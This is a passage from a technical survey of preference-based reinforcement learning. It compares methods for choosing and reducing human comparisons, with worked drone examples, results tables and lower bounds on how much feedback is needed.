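The main experiments compared SP3O, with segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps, with three other methods that don't use a reward model: P3O, the zeroth-order method and Online DPO. Online DPO applies DPO's loss to new pairs generated by the current policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version in which a language model picks the better answer, because asking people at every step would cost too much.

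Every policy started from random weights and was updated 100 times, with 10 new trajectories per update. Scripted annotators gave 50 simulated votes on every pair. The researchers ran 100 seeds per setting and varied trajectory length. The table shows how the final reward per step changed as trajectories got longer.

| Robot | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | Zeroth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | Improved | Improved | Stayed flat | Got worse |
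| HalfCheetah (two legs) | Stayed flat | Got worse | Stayed flat | Got worse |
| Swimmer (a chain of links in fluid) | Improved | Got worse | Got worse | Got worse |

At the longest trajectory length, SP3O with at least one of its three segment lengths beat every other method on all three robots. With 100 seeds, this is unlikely to be chance. It also makes sense that one judgement of a long trajectory gives little information about any particular action in it.

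The comparison favours SP3O in other ways, though. SP3O's result is the best of three settings, while the other method had only one. The scripted annotator knew the rewards that followed each segment, so its judgement of a five-step clip could also reflect hundreds of steps that a person wouldn't have seen. The researchers also left out robots whose runs often end early, as a drone's run does when it crashes. Most importantly, they didn't test SP3O against a method with a reward model, so the results don't show whether leaving out the reward model is worthwhile.

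### 225,000 answers and upwards

At each update, P3O and Online DPO compared all 45 pairs of ten trajectories. With 50 votes per pair and 100 updates, each training run used 45 × 50 × 100 = 225,000 votes. The zeroth-order method used fewer because it can only pair an ordinary trajectory with an altered one, and there were five of each.

SP3O needed far more. The researchers matched the methods on the total number of steps shown to the annotator, so shorter segments meant more pairs. For trajectories of 1,000 steps, the totals are:

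| Method | Pairs per update | Answers per training run |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order | 25 | 125,000 |
| P3O and Online DPO | 45 | 225,000 |
| SP3O, 50-step segments | 900 | 4.5 million |
| SP3O, 20-step segments | 2,250 | 11.25 million |
| SP3O, 5-step segments | 9,000 | 45 million |

If a drone made ten decisions a second, the 1,000 flights in a run would take about 28 hours. With either P3O or SP3O, 50 annotators who watched a pair once for each vote would need 12,500 hours in total, or 250 hours each. The five-step segments would last half a second each, which is probably too short for a person to judge.

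The 50 votes may not all be necessary. Assmus and colleagues separately trained a language model to produce less toxic text, where the only feedback was which of two passages a program preferred, so $D$ was either 1 or −1. SP3O still worked, and did about as well as P3O on short texts. Using one vote instead of 50 would cut P3O's total on the robots to 4,500 answers, but nobody has shown that the robots would still learn.

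Christiano and colleagues trained similar simulated robots with 700 human comparisons. They needed fewer than SP3O mainly because a reward model lets the algorithm reuse answers. Once an annotator has rejected a few flights that scrape the frame, the model can give a low reward to scraping in every later flight. SP3O makes a few passes over each batch of answers, then discards it, because the importance weights become unreliable as the policy moves away from the one that flew the segments. If the drone starts scraping the frame again 50 updates later, annotators have to reject scraping again.

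When answers are discarded after use, a mistaken answer affects only one round of updates, and there is no reward model for the policy to exploit. But this approach needs hundreds or thousands of times as many answers, and whether the advantage justifies them depends on who is answering.

Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only situations where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest replacing people with a fixed rule or an AI annotator. A rule makes sense when ranking outcomes is easier than scoring them, as in the cancer example, but writing one involves much of the same work as writing a reward function. An AI annotator could compare millions of pairs if it can judge flying. They also suggest choosing more informative pairs and training a preference model to replace human judgements, though they concede that such a model may have problems similar to those of a reward model.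 Zhang and Ying suggest carrying information from earlier answers into later updates through momentum, which adds a fraction of each previous step to the next one. The zeroth-order method already used a form of momentum in the robot experiments, but it still got worse on all three robots as trajectories grew longer.

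## Choosing which pairs to show

A person can answer several hundred comparisons in an hour, but choosing the pairs at random wastes many of them. If one clip shows a drone flying through the gap and the other shows it hitting the wall, a reward model that has learned from a few crashes can already predict the answer. If the two clips are almost identical, the annotator has to guess or skip the pair. Near-identical pairs become more common during training, because a policy that has settled on one way of flying keeps producing similar clips.

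### Three possible rewards and two questions

Suppose an annotator cares about only one thing, which could be speed, smoothness or distance from the frame, and the algorithm considers the three equally likely. It can show one of two pairs:

- Pair 1 sets a fast, smooth flight through the middle of the gap against a slow, jerky one that nearly touches the frame.
- Pair 2 sets a fast, jerky flight that nearly touches the frame against a slow, smooth one through the middle.

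All three candidates predict the same answer to pair 1, so asking about it rules out none of them. In pair 2, choosing the fast flight rules out smoothness and distance, and choosing the slow one rules out speed. The first answer has a probability of 1/3 and the second 2/3, so pair 2 rules out 1.33 candidates on average.

In practice, people care about several things at once and make mistakes, so algorithms reweight the candidates after each answer instead of discarding any. They multiply each candidate's weight by the probability of that answer under that candidate, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

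### Disagreement and volume removal

To find pairs on which the networks in the ensemble disagreed, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, used each network to predict the answers, and showed the pairs for which the predicted probabilities varied most. If the three candidates above were the networks, the variance would be 0 for pair 1 and 0.22 for pair 2. The researchers called the rule a crude approximation, and in their tests with scripted answers it hurt performance on some tasks. One possible reason is that networks can disagree about a strange tumble that the policy will never repeat, and resolving that disagreement doesn't improve the policy.

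In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) modelled the reward as a weighted sum of a few chosen features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. Every possible set of weights is a point in a continuous space. Each answer makes part of that space less plausible, and the algorithm looks for the pair of trajectories expected to remove the most volume from it. The algorithm computes new trajectories that obey the physics of the vehicle, so it isn't limited to recorded clips. In simulated driving, it found the desired reward faster than methods that chose questions passively or picked them from a fixed set. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of questions needed and ran a user study.

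### The most uncertain pairs can be the hardest to judge

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a robot reaching for a plate to show a problem with volume removal. If the preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 m/s, removing half of the possibilities with one question means asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 m/s is better, which nobody can answer by watching.

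The same thing happens with the drone if the algorithm can also show pair 3, two almost identical flights. Every candidate gives each answer a probability of 50%, so either answer halves all three weights. Volume removal counts this as removing 1.5 candidates' worth of weight, more than the 1.33 for pair 2, but rescaling restores the weights to what they were. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice always gets the highest possible score under this rule. They think the rule works in practice only because the optimiser usually stops at some other pair first.

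Their alternative is expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \text{average over candidates of } H(\text{answer} \mid \text{candidate}).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which for a two-way choice is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about what the annotator will say, and the second is the annotator's own uncertainty. A pair therefore scores well only if the algorithm cannot predict the answer and the annotator can give it confidently.

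| Pair | Disagreement (variance) | Candidates' worth of weight removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one flight better in every way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: fast against smooth and central | 0.22 | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| 3: almost identical | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Disagreement also avoids pair 3 in this table, but real ensembles do worse, as the results below show.

In four simulated tasks with 100 simulated annotators, choosing pairs by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. The annotators also made fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with random pairs. Random pairs are often uninformative but apparently not especially hard to judge. Volume removal selects hard pairs because it searches for the pair closest to a tie.

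Bıyık and colleagues then asked 15 people about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects, and 12 people about a physical robot arm. Everyone answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each one. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. However, the rewards had only a few features, and participants ranked those features beforehand to keep their answers consistent.

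The same framework can include an "about equal" button. With the setting used in the simulations, the model predicts that people will press it 46% of the time when two returns are equal and 10% of the time when they differ by 3. The framework can also decide when to stop asking questions. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for the annotator's time from each question's expected information gain, and stops when no remaining question has a gain larger than its penalty. If the penalty is 0.1 bits per question, the algorithm stops once no pair is expected to provide more than 0.1 bits.

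These methods need an accurate model of how people choose, and a reward simple enough that they can track every plausible version of it. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the second requirement by replacing the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. Neural reward models have far too many weights to track every plausible version, so most deep methods still use ensembles.

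### CLARIFY: learning which pairs people can answer

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, learn from the annotator's skipped pairs. Their method works offline, on a fixed set of recordings. It trains a network to turn each clip into 16 numbers, which serve as its position in a space, and it uses two losses to arrange the clips:

- The ambiguity loss moves two clips apart if the annotator could choose between them, and together if the annotator skipped the pair.
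- The quadrilateral loss takes two answered pairs and moves the two winners towards each other, the two losers towards each other, and winners away from losers. Because it works on pairs of answers, 100 answers provide 4,950 training examples.

The program then estimates the distances at which clear answers outnumber skips and favours new pairs at those distances. Among the pairs that pass this filter, it shows those for which the reward ensemble's predictions differ most.

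The main tests used a scripted annotator that skipped any pair whose returns differed by less than half the average clip return. The table shows the share of pairs it could answer. OPRL, an earlier offline method, selects pairs purely by disagreement.

| Task | CLARIFY | Plain reward model | OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm turns a dial | 76% | 47% | 32% |
| Robot arm hammers a nail | 63% | 50% | 13% |
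| Robot arm sweeps an object into place | 69% | 37% | 26% |
| Two-legged walker walks | 47% | 36% | 16% |

Selecting pairs by the networks' disagreement produced some that were too similar to judge, and wasted seven out of eight questions on the hammering task. This is probably because the networks soon agree about large differences, so most of their remaining disagreement is about small ones.

OPRL still trained better policies than the plain reward model on all nine tasks, which suggests that its few answers were more informative. But the paper reports success rates of both 14% and 57% for the plain model on the dial task with the same 1,000 comparisons, so the measured difference between OPRL and the plain model may not be reliable.

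CLARIFY did better than every competing method on all nine tasks, with budgets of 200 to 1,000 comparisons. On the dial task, it succeeded 78% of the time, against 57% for OPRL. On the hammering task, CLARIFY succeeded 27% of the time and OPRL 15%, while training on the true reward reached 72%. When the scripted annotator skipped more pairs, CLARIFY still came first on eight of the nine tasks.

Clear pairs aren't enough on their own. When Mu and colleagues chose only the pairs most likely to be clear, success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on the sweeping task. They suspect that these pairs were too similar to one another. For example, an annotator who only compares crashes with clean flights can judge every pair correctly, but those judgements don't teach the drone anything about smoothness.

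### How human accuracy changes with the difference in return

The scripted annotator's skipping rule is based on the assumption that people struggle to judge pairs with close returns. Mu and colleagues checked this by judging 1.5-second clips themselves. They chose pairs whose returns differed by 10, 100 or 300 on the dial and hammering tasks, and by 1, 10 or 30 on the walking task. They labelled 20 pairs for each difference, over three seeds. As the difference grew, they could answer a larger share of the pairs, and their answers agreed with the true reward more often.

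They also trained the walker on their own answers, with 100 comparisons in each of three runs:

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a clear answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Final return | 421 | 266 |

For every 100 pairs shown, CLARIFY therefore obtained about 55 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, while OPRL obtained about 36 correct and 18 wrong. Getting fewer wrong answers may matter as much as getting more correct ones.

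The annotators were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well and followed written instructions based on the parts of the true reward. For the walker, they had to compare stability first, then speed, then posture. People who judged by their own idea of good walking would probably agree with the true reward less often. The trend with return difference is still plausible, and it fits the user study on easy questions.

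### PB2: several policies that fly differently

If every recent flight looks the same, no selection rule can find a useful pair of clips. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB2*, therefore train three policies at once and compare clips from different policies.

One policy, the anchor, maximises the learned reward. The other two also receive a bonus for being recognisable. A separate network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that each policy produced a given state, and a policy's bonus is proportional to the logarithm of its own probability. That logarithm is about −0.1 when the discriminator assigns the right policy a probability of 90%, and about −1.1 when it assigns all three the same probability. One drone might learn to approach the gap from above and another from the left. To keep the two policies useful as well as different, the bonus applies only while a policy's predicted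 return is at least 90% of the anchor's. Both policies also restart from a copy of the anchor after each round of questions.

A script gave all the answers, choosing at random when two returns were within a set percentage of each other. The budgets were 100 comparisons for the walker and a two-legged runner, 250 for faster walking and 1,000 for a four-legged robot. PB2 performed about as well as QPA, which draws random pairs from a single policy's latest behaviour, when all the script's answers were correct. With random answers for pairs within 10%, PB2's walker reached a return of about 750, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE.

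The results were mixed with very few comparisons. In a maze, PB2 scored lowest of five methods after 8 comparisons (19, against 30 to 36 for the others) and highest after 20 (146, against 111 for the next best). These scores are averages over five seeds and vary widely.

Driss and colleagues also tested whether an ensemble could provide the variety by itself. They kept the three policies but removed the bonus and gave each policy its own reward network. This did no better than QPA, because the networks had become so similar that the policies behaved alike. This similarity may also help explain why selecting pairs by disagreement has had mixed results.

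It is still an open question whether people find these pairs easier to judge. The discriminator can tell policies apart by details that nobody would notice in a video. Two flights can also look completely different but be equally good, which leaves the annotator with no clear answer.

### UBP2: planning towards what the model does not know

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, use uncertainty to decide how the agent moves as well as which clips it shows. The agent learns a model of its own dynamics and, before each action, simulates hundreds of short action sequences. It scores each sequence by

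$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\hat r_t+\lambda_r u^r_t+\lambda_d u^d_t\big)+\gamma^H\big(\hat Q_H+\lambda_q u^q_H\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\hat Q_H$ the return expected after the $H$ simulated steps, and the $u$ terms the uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and that later return. The weights $\lambda$ adjust automatically. Once the comparisons run out, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary policy learned along the way.

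Each reward network predicts the probability that the first clip in a pair is preferred, and the program ranks pairs by the mean plus the standard deviation of these predictions. This rule is odd because it can give a high score to a pair whose answer is useless, and because the score can depend on the order of the clips. In the earlier example, pair 1 has a useless answer but scores 1.0 when the better flight is listed first, while pair 2 scores 0.80 or 1.14 depending on the order.

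It still worked in tests on ten robot-arm tasks with scripted answers. The budgets ranged from 500 comparisons for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering. The table shows success averaged over all of training, so methods that learn faster score higher.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1% |
| No bonus for reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about later return | 74.3% |
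| No bonus for dynamics uncertainty | 69.8% |
| No uncertainty bonuses and no ranking of pairs | 62.6% |
| Best competitor without a dynamics model | 61.6% |

Removing only the ranking lowered average success to 69.3%, about half the drop from removing both the ranking and all the bonuses. The ranking also beat selection by disagreement and by entropy on the harder tasks where Nabail and colleagues compared them. The bonus for reward uncertainty, the part most closely tied to preferences, made almost no difference, while the bonus for dynamics uncertainty added six points. Much of the gain therefore comes from learning faster how the robot moves.

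The advantage did not hold on a running task where the agent had to learn from camera images. A competing method without a dynamics model did better.

The dynamics bonus is also the most worrying part for a drone, because it sends the aircraft into manoeuvres that its model predicts badly. Nabail and colleagues tried reversing the bonuses after training to make the robot arm cautious, and success on the sweeping task fell from 36% to 6%. They suspect the uncertainty estimates are useful for exploring but not a reliable measure of risk, so a real drone would need other protection while it gathers clips.

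## How many comparisons are needed

Each choice between two clips gives the algorithm at most one bit of information, however well it selects the pairs. One bit can halve the number of possibilities, so picking one behaviour out of $N$ takes at least $\log_2 N$ answers. If a drone could fly through the gap in 1,000 distinguishable ways, finding the one the annotator likes best would take at least 10 answers, and with a million ways it would take at least 20.

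### What mistakes do to the minimum

Suppose the annotator gives the wrong answer with probability $p$, independently each time. Each answer then carries at most

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, and the minimum number of answers is $\log_2 N$ divided by this amount.

| Wrong answers | Bits per answer | Minimum multiplied by | Answers to find one of 1,000 behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
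| 0% | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 | 343 |

An annotator who is right six times out of ten is therefore close to useless. The calculation also assumes that errors average out, but someone who takes every steeply banked turn for the start of a crash will repeat that error no matter how often they are asked.

Real budgets far exceed this minimum. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to hop, while 700 correct answers could in principle single out one behaviour from $2^{700}$. One reason for the gap is that an answer provides a full bit only if the algorithm had assigned both possible answers equal probability. If it had assigned one of them a probability of 90%, the answer provides 0.47 bits on average. People also often cannot judge the pairs that would split the possibilities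 evenly, and the agent has to discover a behaviour before anyone can compare it with others.

The minimum is more useful for checking what a few answers can achieve. Choosing one of ten levels for each of ten reward weights takes 33 bits, so no method can do it with 20 answers unless it already knows something about the weights.

### Longer flights and missing behaviour

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how many recorded trajectories a learner needs if it sees only one verdict on each. They start with a verdict that is a noisy score, correct on average. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, then getting within $\epsilon$ of the best policy's return takes roughly

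$$\frac{C\,H^4}{\epsilon^2}$$

trajectories, where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ measures how well the recordings cover the best policy's behaviour. This assumes that the learner's networks can represent the true reward and the values that follow from it. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on $H$ and $\epsilon$.

For a fixed $\epsilon$, doubling the length of a flight multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 16. If the team accepts a fixed percentage shortfall instead, $\epsilon$ doubles too and the number grows only fourfold. A learner that receives a reward at every step needs fewer flights by a factor of $H$. A ten-second flight with ten decisions a second has $H = 100$, so relying on a single verdict could take 100 times as many flights.

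The lower bound comes from a simple example. At each step the agent picks one of two actions, one of them slightly better, and moves to the same next state either way, so there are no dynamics to learn. The recordings contain both actions equally often, so there is no need to explore. The only difficulty is working out from noisy totals which action was better at each step.

The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the best policy takes an action to how often the recorded flights take it in the same situation. If the best policy always enters the gap at 5 m/s and one recorded flight in 50 does, $C$ is at least 50. If no recorded flight does, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

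For comparisons, Ren and Xie prove a guarantee with the same terms multiplied by a factor that they treat as a constant of the preference model, although it depends on $H$. With the Bradley-Terry formula used so far, the factor is about 300 for five-step trajectories and 44,000 for ten-step ones. It grows because an annotator who sees two flights of very different quality almost always picks the better one, so the choice gives little information about how much better it is. They don't prove a lower bound for comparisons, so the number actually needed may be far smaller.

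Some goals are much harder to learn, such as one where a drone must choose correctly between left and right at each of 20 gates and a flight succeeds only if every choice is right. About one in a million random flights succeeds, and the rest all get the same label. By Ren and Xie's bound, a learner given only these labels could need more than 260,000 flights to do reasonably well. An annotator who compares two failures and prefers the drone that got further gives information that the success labels leave out. This is a good reason to ask people which flight was better, not just whether each one succeeded.

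### The annotator's competence

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) models the annotator with two numbers, deliberateness and knowledge. Deliberateness ranges from choosing at random to always choosing the trajectory the annotator scores higher. Knowledge is how close the annotator's idea of the reward is to the true one. A hurried pilot may know good flying but still choose carelessly. A careful novice may consistently prefer slow flights when the task rewards speed, and asking for more comparisons won't correct that error.

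Their algorithm starts from $N$ existing comparisons and then asks for $K$ more. Before each new question it draws two plausible guesses at the reward and the environment's behaviour, computes the best policy for each guess, runs both policies and asks which trajectory is better. The bound on how far the final policy falls short is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}},$$

apart from logarithmic terms, where $S$ is the number of possible states and $A$ the number of actions. Asking four times as many questions halves it. The bound also falls exponentially as $N$ grows, and faster with a more competent annotator. The exponential rate is hard to square with the one-bit limit, since 100 answers cannot settle the best action in 1,000 unrelated states, whoever gives them.

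In simulations on two small benchmarks, the shortfall shrank as the simulated annotator's deliberateness or knowledge increased, or as the number of initial comparisons increased. More initial comparisons helped even when the annotator was mediocre. However, the algorithm needs to know or estimate how competent the annotator is.

None of these results gives a usable estimate of how many comparisons a drone would need. Dividing each coordinate of its position and velocity into ten intervals produces a million states, and the number of comparisons needed to guarantee that the shortfall stays within a given limit grows with the square of the number of states. The theory is more useful for identifying what increases the number of comparisons needed, such as long trajectories, recordings that miss the best behaviour, and annotators who don't know what good performance is.

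### Budgets in experiments

The first table covers experiments in which people answered.

| Task | Source | Human comparisons | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot does a backflip | Lee and colleagues | 50 | at most 1 hour |
| Robot arm opens a door | Taranovic and colleagues | 50 from each of ten people | – |
| Two-legged walker walks | Mu and colleagues | 100 | – |
| Four-legged robot waves a leg | Lee and colleagues | 200 | at most 1 hour |
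| Simulated robots run, hop and balance | Christiano and colleagues | 700 | 35–60 minutes, at 3–5 seconds each |
| Hopping robot does backflips | Christiano and colleagues | 900 | under 1 hour |
| Atari games | Christiano and colleagues | 5,500 | about 5 hours |

Comparison budgets span a much wider range when a script supplies the judgements. The second table includes a walking test from *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), the drone study covered later.

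| Task | Source | Scripted comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker walks | Driss and colleagues (PB2) | 100 |
| Two-legged walker walks | Merk and colleagues | 1,000 |
| Robot-arm and walking tasks, from recordings | Mu and colleagues (CLARIFY) | 200–1,000 |
| Three locomotion tasks | Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | 1,400 |
| Robot arm closes a door | Nabail and colleagues (UBP2) | 500 |
| Robot arm hammers a nail | Nabail and colleagues (UBP2) | 10,000 |
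| Robot-arm tasks | Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | 2,500–50,000 |
| Three simulated robots, no reward model | Assmus and colleagues (SP3O) | 4.5–45 million |

At four seconds each, 1,000 comparisons would take a person a little over an hour, which is reasonable to ask. Most of the robot-arm budgets in the second table are too large to ask of a person. Most experiments with people stop at a few hours of work, so they cannot show whether people could teach the harder tasks.

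### Why these budgets are hard to compare

Three of the results above are for a simulated two-legged walker, with returns out of 1,000. Driss and colleagues reached about 750 with 100 scripted comparisons, some of them answered at random. Merk and colleagues reached 815 with 1,000 scripted comparisons, and Mu and colleagues reached 421 with 100 human comparisons. These results don't show that Driss and colleagues' method is ten times as efficient as Merk and colleagues', because the experiments differed in other ways. Merk and colleagues used PPO, which got only 931 on this task with the true reward, and they reported the best evaluation during training, averaged over three seeds. Mu and colleagues reported the final return, and their agent learned from fixed recordings, so it couldn't try anything new.

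The annotator's time also depends on clip length. With 1.5-second clips, 700 comparisons contain 35 minutes of footage, while with complete ten-second flights they contain almost four hours. Longer clips also give more information per comparison, so a method that uses them can appear to need less feedback while taking more of the annotator's time.

It also matters whether a budget counts questions or answers. In CLARIFY's hammering test, the script could judge only 13% of the pairs that OPRL selected, so 1,000 questions would have produced 130 usable answers.

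Tuning is the least visible source of extra comparisons. Researchers usually try different learning rates, network sizes and schedules before the runs that appear in a paper. Trying 20 settings with 1,000 comparisons each is easy with a scripted annotator. Every online run produces its own clips, so people would have to give 20,000 new answers, which would take about 22 hours at four seconds each. Tuning can matter a lot, as it did for the reward model that Hejna and Sadigh improved without collecting new answers. A drone team that plans for the number of comparisons reported in a paper will probably need more, unless it can choose the settings in advance with a scripted annotator in simulation.

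### Fewer numbers to learn

The most reliable way to reduce the number of answers needed is to narrow the set of possible reward functions before asking the first question. Suppose the drone's reward is a weighted sum of speed, smoothness and distance from the frame. Only the relative weights matter, so the team can fix the weight on speed at 1 and learn the other two. With ten possible levels for each, there are 100 combinations, and identifying the right one takes at least 7 answers, or at least 24 if the annotator is wrong 20% of the time.

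This is why participants in the study by Bıyık and colleagues could teach a simulated car or robot with 15 answers per method, while neural reward models usually need hundreds. Yang and colleagues' method, which reduces the reward to a few hundred numbers, falls in between. It did nearly as well on a four-legged robot with 200 comparisons as with 2,000.

The drawback is that the annotator can express only preferences about things the designer included in the reward. If people dislike the drone's noise and the reward has no term for noise, more comparisons won't help. The designer also has to choose the reward terms by hand again, though not their weights.

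### Learning how the environment works first

A reward model can also learn from data that needs no annotator. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes REED, which trains part of the reward network to capture how states change after each action. The network then needs preferences only to learn which of these changes people like. With 50 preference labels, a walking four-legged robot reached 83% of the performance it had with the true reward, compared with 38% without REED. For a two-legged walker, the figures were 66% and 21%. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), a later paper on the same method, found that REED's advantage over other ways of reducing the need for feedback was most consistent when there was little feedback.

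Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, go further and learn a complete simulator of the environment. The agent plans inside it, and the annotator compares simulated trajectories. In drone navigation, an annotator could reject a crash into the frame without breaking a real drone, provided that the model predicts the crash correctly.

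Their experiments show a saving in runs, not in comparisons. In a simple maze, both their method and PEBBLE received 60 answers from a script that made no mistakes and skipped close pairs:

| Method | Runs while learning the task | Success | Earlier runs to explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 100 | 81% | 150 |
| PEBBLE | 200 | 100% | 150 |
| Learned dynamics | 24 | 56% | 1,000 |
| Learned dynamics | 30 | 100% | 1,000 |
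| Learned dynamics and two demonstrations | 18 | 100% | 1,000 |

For a single user, the learned model took 1,030 runs in total, against 350 for PEBBLE. But the model doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so each additional user needs only 30 more runs. If PEBBLE could reuse its exploration too, the learned model would need fewer runs in total from the sixth user onwards. A company that adapts the same drone to many customers might benefit, while a team training one policy probably wouldn't.

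The demonstrations are the part of the method most likely to reduce the number of comparisons needed. Liu and colleagues train a policy to imitate them, then run it in the learned model, adding more and more randomness to its actions. They assume that the more random of two runs is worse, which gives them ranked pairs without asking anyone to compare them. When the agent saw the same maze only as images, ten imperfect demonstrations raised success from 25% to 69%, with 1,000 comparisons in both cases. PEBBLE never reached the goal in tests with images. Each success rate comes from only 16 test runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

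### Reward models pretrained on related tasks

Opening a door has a lot in common with opening a drawer, yet most methods learn each reward from nothing. PEBBLE needed 25,000 scripted comparisons for the drawer. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, first train a reward model on comparisons from ten other robot-arm tasks. They look for starting weights $\psi$ that minimise

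$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi,D_i),\ D_i\big),$$

where $D_i$ contains the comparisons for task $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and $\alpha$ is a step size. The expression measures the loss after one adjustment to each task, so it favours weights that adapt quickly over weights that do fairly well on every task already.

On six new tasks, the pretrained model used a twentieth as many answers as PEBBLE did at its largest budget. It solved almost all of the tasks nearly every time, and matched training on the true reward on all but button pressing. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few answers. Whenever new answers arrived, Hejna and Sadigh went back to the pretrained weights and adapted them to all the answers so far. Continuing to train the already adapted model worked less well, probably because training on the early answers had moved it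 away from the pretrained weights. The method needed few enough answers that they could also train policies with human users.

The twentyfold figure leaves out the pretraining comparisons. A program generated these from known rewards, but a drone team without such rewards would need people to make the comparisons. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate in *PrefO2O* that the original pretraining used roughly 10,000 labels. When they gave the method only 100 labels on each source task, plus 100 human labels on the new task, it performed poorly on every task.

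### PrefO2O: no comparisons on the new task

Wang and colleagues ask for no comparisons on the new task at all. Graduate students and staff with some experience of robot manipulation made 100 comparisons on each of two or three related tasks. The method then transfers their preferences in several steps:

1. One network turns each clip into a vector, and the program subtracts the vectors of the two clips in a pair. The result describes how the clips differ.
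2. A second network compresses these differences. Its training keeps preferred and rejected directions apart and penalises differences between tasks in the average and spread of the compressed values.
3. On the new task, the program matches pairs of the robot's own clips to the labelled pairs. It uses optimal transport, which looks for the matching that best preserves the distances between pairs.
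4. Each new pair takes the label that most of its matches share, and counts for less if the matches disagree or if the pair looks unlike anything in the original tasks.
5. PEBBLE trains on these labels, starting from a reward model fitted to the original tasks.

A pair in which one arm approaches a window handle more directly could therefore provide the label for a pair in which one arm approaches a block more directly. Wang and colleagues examined the compressed differences and found that the preferred direction corresponded to more progress towards the object, a straighter path and, more weakly, smoother movement.

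In simulation, PrefO2O beat the earlier transfer method PEARL and a method that uses GPT-4o to compare clips. It matched or exceeded a policy trained on scripted answers about the new task, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the head start from the pretrained reward model. When the original tasks used a different robot, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a physical arm, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL.

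The one-bit limit still applies to these results. The information comes from the 200 or 300 answers about other tasks and from the assumption that people want similar things in the new task. That assumption seems reasonable for a drone that has learned to approach a gap smoothly and must now approach a landing pad. It would fail for a preference that never came up before, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If none of the earlier flights took place near people, the drone could not learn from their labels to keep its distance from a crowd.

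## How good the judgements must be

The previous section's estimate of what mistakes cost assumed that annotators make them at random. Often they don't. Papers on preference-based learning use the word "noise" for at least four different things:

- **Slips.** The annotator knows which flight was better and presses the wrong key.
- **Near-ties.** Two flights through the gap differ by a few centimetres, so the annotator guesses.
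- **Errors that depend on what is on screen.** A steep bank looks like the start of a crash, so the annotator rejects the fast, safe flight every time.
- **Disagreement about what is good.** One annotator wants speed and another wants a wide margin from the frame.

Slips cancel out if there are enough comparisons, but the steep-bank error doesn't. When annotators disagree about what is good, nobody has made a mistake, and the designer has to decide whose preferences to follow.

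### Scripted annotators that make mistakes

Most experiments use a script that always picks the segment with the higher return. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with less reliable scripts. Their general formula for a segment of $H$ steps is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r^1_t - \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r^2_t\Big]\Big).$$

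A large $\beta$ makes the script pick the better segment almost every time, and $\beta = 0$ makes it choose at random. With $\gamma$ below 1, later steps count for more, as they might for someone who mostly remembers how a clip ended. The benchmark has six annotators:

| Annotator | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the higher return |
| Stochastic | Follows the formula with $\beta = 1$ |
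| Mistake | Picks the higher return, then reverses 10% of answers |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both returns are below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the returns are close |
| Myopic | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so the end of the clip dominates |

In a two-second clip with 20 steps, the myopic annotator gives 74% of the weight to the last second.

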